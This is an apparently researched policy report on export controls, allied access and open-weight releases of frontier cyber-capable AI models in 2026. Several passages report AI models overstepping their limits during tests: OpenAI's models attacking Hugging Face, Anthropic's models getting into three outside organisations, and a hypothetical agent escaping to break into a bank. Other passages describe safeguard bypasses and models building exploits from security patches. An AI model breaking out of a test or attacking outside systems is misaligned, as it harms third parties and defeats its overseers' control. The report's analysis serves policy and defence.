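On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its product around Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on sanctions protects. Anthropic did not join the suit.

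Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and there is no public sign that the court has ruled on them. Federal courts usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the challenged order, but they can still hear it if the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion could make that argument, because Lutnick had reserved the right on 26 June to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Without a ruling, Commerce can use the same theory against another developer.

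In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon, calling the department's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). That case concerned the supply-chain blacklisting, and the judge did not decide whether Commerce could restrict Fable 5.

### The cost of launching without agreement

Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, lost its best public model for nearly three weeks while it was preparing for an IPO. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. That was too strong in hindsight, but on 12 June Anthropic had no date for the models' return. OpenAI's 12-day limited preview did much less commercial damage because it delayed new business, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

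Anthropic says that before the launch it let officials test the model, told them the release date and heard no objection. This consultation alone did not protect the company once Amazon reported the bypass. It needed an approval that officials would stand by after bad news, but no procedure existed for granting one. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and officials had not yet written the voluntary framework it called for.

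In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to return Mythos 5 to its other partners, but on 30 June it was coordinating with the government on doing so. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

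Developers could also respond in ways that make everyone less safe. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models hadn't reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. A developer might therefore avoid advertising how dangerous its model is, or test it less thoroughly. It might also hesitate to let outsiders look for jailbreaks, after a finding that Anthropic considered minor led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to Anthropic's product.

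## What restricted release means for other countries

The June export controls also cut off customers in allied countries, whose governments had no part in the decision. Some of those governments had spent the spring asking for access to Mythos Preview, and they now knew that American officials could revoke any access they obtained.

### How the dependence works

A hospital in Lisbon runs much the same operating systems and browsers as a hospital in Ohio, so it also benefits when Microsoft uses a restricted model to fix Windows. But every country also has software that few others use. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said that Japanese banks relatively often run systems on their own premises, and that outside vendors help to build them (Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026)). Microsoft won't search that code for flaws,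 so somebody in Japan has to, and the best tools for the job belong to a few American companies.

Those tools can disappear within hours. In June, businesses that used Anthropic's models through big cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else, because the order applied to the models' supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for a supplier's failure don't cover this case, since the supplier is obeying the law and can't fix the problem. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tool while its attackers, who still have open-weight models and stolen accounts, lose very little.

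### Access as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued in August 2026 that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models and produce all fifty of the top-ranked ones, so every other country depends on decisions made there. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger is mostly in the future but expect it to grow as models improve.

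Almost all countries probably can't build their own frontier model, which would be the obvious remedy for restricted access. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A government that paid for one competitive model would soon have to pay several times as much for the next.

They recommend combining several cheaper protections. The table uses their cost estimates where available. The other judgements apply to a country with a solid budget but no frontier developer.

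| Remedy | Estimated cost | Can a middle-sized state afford it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | $3–5 billion for the computers, and over $1 billion per training run by 2027 | No | Needs repeating at a higher price |
| National computers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes | The models trail the best ones |
| Adapting open-weight models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Yes | The same |
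| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes | Specialists may leave for better-paid jobs abroad |
| Sharing computers with neighbouring countries | Varies | Yes, for a share | Partners must agree who comes first in a crisis |
| Negotiating guaranteed access | Little money | Only with something to offer | The other government may break its word |

Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing by 2030, which would probably cover the second, third and fourth rows of the table for years. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

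A fallback model run on national computers would still be useful, because sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first don't require the best model. Finding out whether a flaw is exploitable may require it, and in July the leading open-weight model was still far behind the closed ones at writing exploits. So a middle-sized state can afford a fallback that keeps its defenders working through a shutdown, but not one as good as the tools they lost.

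Guaranteed access would fill that gap, and it depends less on money than the other remedies do. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to ask for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some form of redress. Some countries have leverage in such talks. The Netherlands has ASML, which leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. A country without such leverage may have to accept conditions, as the United Arab Emirates did when it agreed to limit its cooperation with China.

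They also advise organisations to use two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve on local machines. In practice, that preference means choosing one American supplier and one Chinese, and a close American ally will find it hard to put a service run from China inside its power grid. A second American supplier is more realistic, and would have helped in June, when the order covered only Anthropic's models. That month the US government similarly advised its own national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep control of their systems.

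One of the three objections the paper answers is that export controls on software always fail. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000 because the knowledge spread anyway. The paper replies that controls fail slowly, and a country locked out for months suffers in the meantime. That reply is reasonable, though the paper gives no example of a foreign operator that suffered a break-in because it lacked a restricted model.

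Another objection is that models' cyber abilities may level off, which would let cheaper models catch up. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy makes that much less likely than it looked in the summer.

The last objection is that June was an aberration, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and so have strong reason to resist another shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. They admit that they are generalising from a single case, but a government has reason to plan for a repeat if it thinks one is fairly likely, and Commerce has never given up its claim to the power.

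Even so, they warn governments against letting AI crowd out ordinary security. They write that a country short of money would almost certainly get more protection per pound today from basic security for infrastructure than from training a model.

### Who obtained access

Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos Preview, and it published its results in April. Developers benefit from giving the institute access because it offers them expert testing by a government that many other governments trust. By early June, some British financial institutions also had access, The Next Web reported. But the institute had not received the newer Mythos 5.1 by 10 September, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI did let the institute test both Astra models.

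Japan sought access to Mythos through the US Treasury. On 12 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met officials from Japan's three largest banks in Tokyo, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them the model (Jiji Press, *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). Katayama, who also met Bessent, recalled him promising access in about two weeks. It took three weeks, and on 2 June she announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could use Mythos Preview, and that Japan already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

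Katayama declined to name the banks because the contracts were between private companies. Yet she described the supplier as "a private company, at least in principle", and said the US government was taking a leading role. She had argued for putting finance first because banks move huge sums across borders instantly, but had also asked for other critical sectors to get access.

The export controls came ten days later. On 18 June the chair of Japan's banking lobby warned that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI models posed a serious threat (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026)). By 24 June, with Anthropic's supply suspended, Katayama had met executives of Google's parent company and announced that the three banks were eligible for an advanced Google tool, according to *3 Japan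 Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*.

The European Union waited longest for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which it had sought since April (heise online, *Anthropic opens Mythos*). Meanwhile, by 11 May, OpenAI was discussing access to its own cyber model with the European Commission, the EU's executive (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Commission officials were due in San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access in person (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Within days, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

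The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, and the export controls interrupted them. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which it may use only for defence. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, but it had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released to the public a week earlier, and the more specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

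That spring Anthropic also planned to extend access to European and British banks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). In June Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach "much further".

These governments negotiated access separately. Britain had a testing institute that developers valued, Japan had a finance minister who could raise the matter with Bessent, and the EU had a large market and was willing to wait. A smaller country without these advantages had no published criteria to meet and no obvious office to apply to.

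### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU can restrict models as well as ask for them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini (2026)).

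*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the company. If the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. Developers of the most advanced models must address several large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

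Unlike the United States, the EU therefore has a published law that allows a government to take a dangerous model off the market. But withdrawing a model from Europe is of limited use against cyberattacks, because a criminal elsewhere could still use it against a European power station. The Commission's powers also don't let it order Anthropic to supply Mythos to a Greek waterworks. They are better suited to making a developer improve its safeguards, which would protect people everywhere.

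The AI Office is also small for the job. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission wants 38 more staff, if the 2027 budget allows.

The AI Office's first big case concerns the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's got into three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor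 the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act may give the companies a defence. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal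 research.

The result may depend on what "into service" means. The evaluator Apollo Research thinks the Act arguably applies as soon as a company deploys a model internally. On that reading, the exemption would cover training and early experiments but not a model that staff already use for work. The Commission could also argue that a test that reaches another company's live servers has become a real-world test, though the developers could reply that they never meant to run one. If the companies win, the Act will be weakest at the stage of development in which the summer's break-ins happened.

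The Commission is in an awkward position because it may soon investigate the two companies whose models its own cybersecurity agency uses. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". There is no public sign that he would retaliate by limiting access to models, but his administration showed in June that it could, and European officials will presumably have that in mind when they set a fine.

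### China's position and the talks with Washington

China is the other country that can give or refuse access to leading models, and its government has begun to sound more worried about them. On 3 November its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

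Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). But an essay doesn't bind any company. The planned standards could turn out strict or loose, and they could also affect other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might hold back future open-weight models, for example if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. A country that relies on Chinese models as insurance against an American shutdown would then have replaced its dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

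After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that this did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

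The incident channel could be the most useful of these steps for infrastructure. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The two countries seem much less likely to agree on who should get the strongest models, since Lutnick justified the June order partly by the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use them.

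### Common standards or a search for alternatives

Restriction could bring American allies closer together, because those that want access have a reason to adopt similar vetting rules and security requirements. There are some signs of this. In July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's cyber abilities. The European Commission and ENISA are writing a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, but Meta has not.

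It could also drive allies away. After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though a US ally for decades, paid for its own system, Galileo.

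So far, there is more evidence of allies asking for American models than of allies abandoning them. Japan responded to the loss of one American supplier by turning to another. Britain and the EU are spending heavily on domestic AI, but Britain's computing plan dates from January 2025 and its £500 million fund for domestic AI firms opened in April 2026, so the June shutdown can't have caused either. Many such programmes also rely on American partners, even though they are supposed to provide independence from the United States. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

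The comparison with Galileo is also limited because a navigation satellite works for years after launch, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months and its replacement costs more. Allies who lose confidence in their access to American models are therefore more likely to download open-weight models than to build rivals to Mythos. If many did, American developers could no longer monitor how those allies used AI for security work, and the allies would have less reason to adopt American rules for vetting users.

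## How long a restriction protects: open-weight models and the time needed to patch

Allies may turn to open-weight models because nobody can switch them off, and attackers can use them for the same reason. Once anyone can download a model that is as good at attack as a restricted one, the restriction no longer protects people from that level of ability. Until then, it gives them time to patch their systems. How much that helps depends on how long open models take to catch up and how fast people patch.

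### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Before the weights came out, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the model together. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

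Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 24%. These scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never achieved the top result, which is running arbitrary code inside the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten.

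One success in ten is weak evidence, since the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The cyber range also had no active defenders and contained a planted attack route. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench and is less certain than other models' ratings.

The institutes had also switched off the closed American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary criminal would have met refusals and monitoring on the American models but not on Kimi K3, so the gap between what that criminal could do with them and with Kimi K3 was smaller than one would infer from the scores.

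### How far behind open models are

The July results were soon out of date. In October Moonshot released an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Testers usually measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this in July with two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) likewise found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to a closed model four months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's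 index of many cyber benchmarks and a newer model, GLM-5.3. The latest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
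| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the big jump Mythos Preview made in April. They have since done so, though the date is debatable. Anthropic thinks it happened with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived".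 By that account, the head start lasted less than five months.

If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind in August, as Barry's estimate implies, it only matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested one skill, building complete exploits, whereas Epoch AI's index covers many. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress how dangerous Z.ai's model is. Abdullahi's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the result as a near match. But by November Kimi K3.1 Pro was performing like Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's head start lasted about seven months at most.

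Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, so GPT-6 Astra probably has no open-weight equivalent yet. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one should appear between January and April 2027.

### What a head start is worth

The same lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears can be ample for one operator and nearly useless for another, because operators patch at different speeds. As an illustration not based on measurements, suppose that a patch is ready on the day a restriction begins, and that the share of machines without it halves every *h* months. If the open-weight model appears after *L* months, the share still unpatched is 2^(−*L*/*h*).

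With a lag of six months, a group of operators that halves its unpatched share every month has about 2% of that share left when the open model arrives, while a group that takes a year to halve it has about 71% left.

| Time to halve the unpatched share | Left after 4 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 25% | 6% |
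| 12 months | 79% | 71% | 50% |

This formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *h*, so patching twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the length of the restriction. Extending a restriction from six months to a year does almost nothing for the fast group, but it gives the slow group time to patch another fifth of its machines.

A real head start protects less than this, because defenders have to find the flaw and write the patch before anyone can install it. If that takes three of the six months, the slow group has 84% of its machines unpatched at the end instead of 71%. If a fifth of the machines never get a patch because their manufacturers no longer support them, even operators who patch the rest at the monthly rate still have about 21% exposed after six months.

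### How fast patches arrive

A company that runs a cloud service can patch its own servers, and all its customers get the fix at once. Such companies patch about as fast as the top row of the table, or faster. Claude Security's customers, who were working on their own code, also patched quickly. Browsers are patched quickly too, since Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week.

Patches for open-source software take much longer, judging by Anthropic's reports to maintainers. Of the flaws it had reported by 22 May, at least three in five had no known patch on 2 November. If patches arrive at a steady rate, the unpatched share takes at least seven and a half months to halve. A five-month head start would then leave more than 60% of the flaws with no patch available. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every patch and some reports didn't need one.

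Fewer figures are available for industrial equipment. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight attack tools to hit this equipment hardest, because its owners patch rarely and often don't know what they have connected, but gives no numbers. Suppose, again as an illustration, that every plant installs patches at one planned stop a year and that the stops are spread evenly over the year. Even if the patch were ready on the first day of a five-month head start, only about 42% of plants would have patched their controllers by the time the open model came out.

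Restriction therefore gives the most protection to cloud companies and browser makers, which need it least.

### Other ways the ability spreads

Attackers don't always have to wait for an open model, and competitors can shorten the wait by training their own models on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven.

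Sources also disagree about how much of the original model's ability a distilled copy inherits. A White House memorandum of 23 April argued that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Kimi K3's poor results on exploits would fit this, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the memorandum's claim was true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and cites the cyber abilities of the older GLM-5.1 as an example. The jump from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro gives Lebovic some support, because further training can evidently close such a gap, whatever caused it.

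Restricted release probably slows distillation, because a competitor can't easily collect millions of answers from a model that only fifty known organisations can use. To the extent that it does, the restriction is more valuable because open-weight models take longer to catch up.

If someone stole the weights, the head start would end at once, since the thief would have the restricted model itself. There is no public sign that this has happened to Mythos or Astra. Resold access is a smaller problem, since the developer can close the account once it notices. In November the National Cyber Security Centre reported that some attackers were using illicitly resold model access, according to CyberScoop.

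Competitors' closed models often match a restricted model's abilities sooner than open-weight models do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks two weeks after Mythos 5 launched. OpenAI also vetted its model's users, so attackers gained little. But one company's restriction gives no protection if a competitor sells the same ability without vetting buyers.

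### Patches that reveal the flaw

Defenders also reveal flaws when they fix them, because a patch shows which lines of code changed, and a skilled reader can work backwards from the change to the flaw. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on users' machines. In the past, few attackers exploited this gap because working backwards from a patch took scarce expertise.

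Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could build exploits from software patches. The model built 8 working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary account full control of the machine.

By autumn an open-weight model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built a web page that stole a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, though the researchers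 had described it as a security exercise.

The six successes were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials. A petty criminal wouldn't spend that much, but could reuse somebody else's setup. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome and never broke in. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page carrying the attack.

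Even so, the result changes what a head start can do. Glasswing's partners used theirs to produce many patches, and each published patch now helps attackers find machines that lack it. An operator that installs the patch within days is safer, but one that has to wait for next spring's maintenance may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, at least until an attacker would have found it anyway.

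Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them faster. Weekly browser updates may still be too slow when a model can write the attack in less than two days.

### The dispute over open weights

The case for limiting open-weight releases starts with the fact that developers lose control of each copy once it is downloaded. The safeguards that remain in those copies have been weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed on Claude models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

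In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe adds that criminals don't need the best model. A fairly good agent running on private computers could help with several steps of their business, which range from breaking in to managing access to victims' networks, and nobody would be monitoring it. It would also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

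Z.ai argues that restricting access is the greater danger. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos, and said that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. This is a commercial pitch, but defenders do rely on open models, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending its network records to anyone, and no developer can change or withdraw the model during an emergency.

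In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) makes the strongest argument from experience. He wrote in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change. He expected more incidents but not a collapse.

Then came what some people called Black October, a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software such as the coding platform GitLab. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. The disclosures were not themselves attacks, and many probably resulted from defenders' work. But two months is a short time for criminals to build a business around a new model, so the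 lack of a disaster by the end of October was only mildly reassuring.

Some American politicians worry more about American companies using Chinese models for ordinary work. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to reverse, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

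A ban of that kind might reduce infrastructure's dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not stop attackers from downloading the models. Unless an American substitute was ready, it could leave a utility without a defensive tool that its attackers still have. A strong American open model would also be as available to criminals as a Chinese one.

Limits on release also have to cover many developers to work, because any one developer can undo the others' restraint by releasing a capable model with open weights. *Red Lines* (2026), which treats Chinese AI as a growing threat to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release such models.

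Two open-weight developers have tried partial measures. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before the open release. This had a modest effect: the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, while a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5%. Moonshot reports a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model. Zhuo and colleagues had predicted in February that filtering data would achieve little, because a model that reasons well about code can work out attacks it has never seen.

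Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it tested the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In two weeks, operators who halve their number of unpatched machines every month can patch about 29% of them, while those who take a year to halve the number can patch about 3%.

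## Proposals to put release limits into law

Z.ai chose its own two-week delay for GLM-5.3 and could have chosen none. No US federal statute governs when a developer may release a dangerous model either, so officials relied on requests and export controls in June 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious attempts in Congress to fill this gap: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. Anthropic had also been showing lawmakers its own draft, which Politico published in October, but none of the four proposals has become law.

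### Disclosure, blocking and approval

A disclosure law requires a developer to report what it knows about a model but allows release whatever the tests show. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer complies with these laws if it reports dangers honestly and follows its own safety framework.

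Under a blocking law, a developer may release a model unless the government stops the release, which it can do only for a reason that meets the legal test. Under an approval law, the developer has to wait until the government approves the release.

Blocking laws and approval laws give opposite results when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. An approval law would have kept Astra off the market because of that doubt, but a blocking law might not have done so, because the government would have had to show a danger that OpenAI itself had not yet confirmed. An understaffed regulator delays safe models under an approval law and misses dangerous ones under a blocking law.

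In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until the systems met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.

### Which models and which companies

A statute has to identify the models it covers before anyone has tested them. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July used computing power and money, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*:

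| Who is covered | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish transparency reports and report serious incidents |
| Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit |
| Developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Also retain a licensed private verifier for continuing assessment |

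Only about five companies would fall in the bottom row. Because of its revenue and spending tests, FRONTIER would partly regulate companies rather than models, and there is a good case for that. A rule that applied only to finished products would have missed the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test. A rule about companies also covers a model that has become much more dangerous through cheap extra training.

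A small company can also have a dangerous model, but under the July bill, a startup with a very capable model and little revenue would only have to report to the government. A law that closed this gap carelessly could also cover people who don't build their own models. A draft transparency statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. Without a size limit, that definition would cover a hospital that adapts an open-weight model to read its network logs.

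### How the four texts compare

The table lists FRONTIER's rules on emergency orders as they appeared in the July bill. Trahan published a summary of the revised version on 19 November, and Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
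| Before release | No approval needed | Approval needed | Model must meet government standards | No approval needed |
| Who must prove what | Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk | Developer must earn approval | Developer must meet the standards | Commerce must prove an imminent danger in court |
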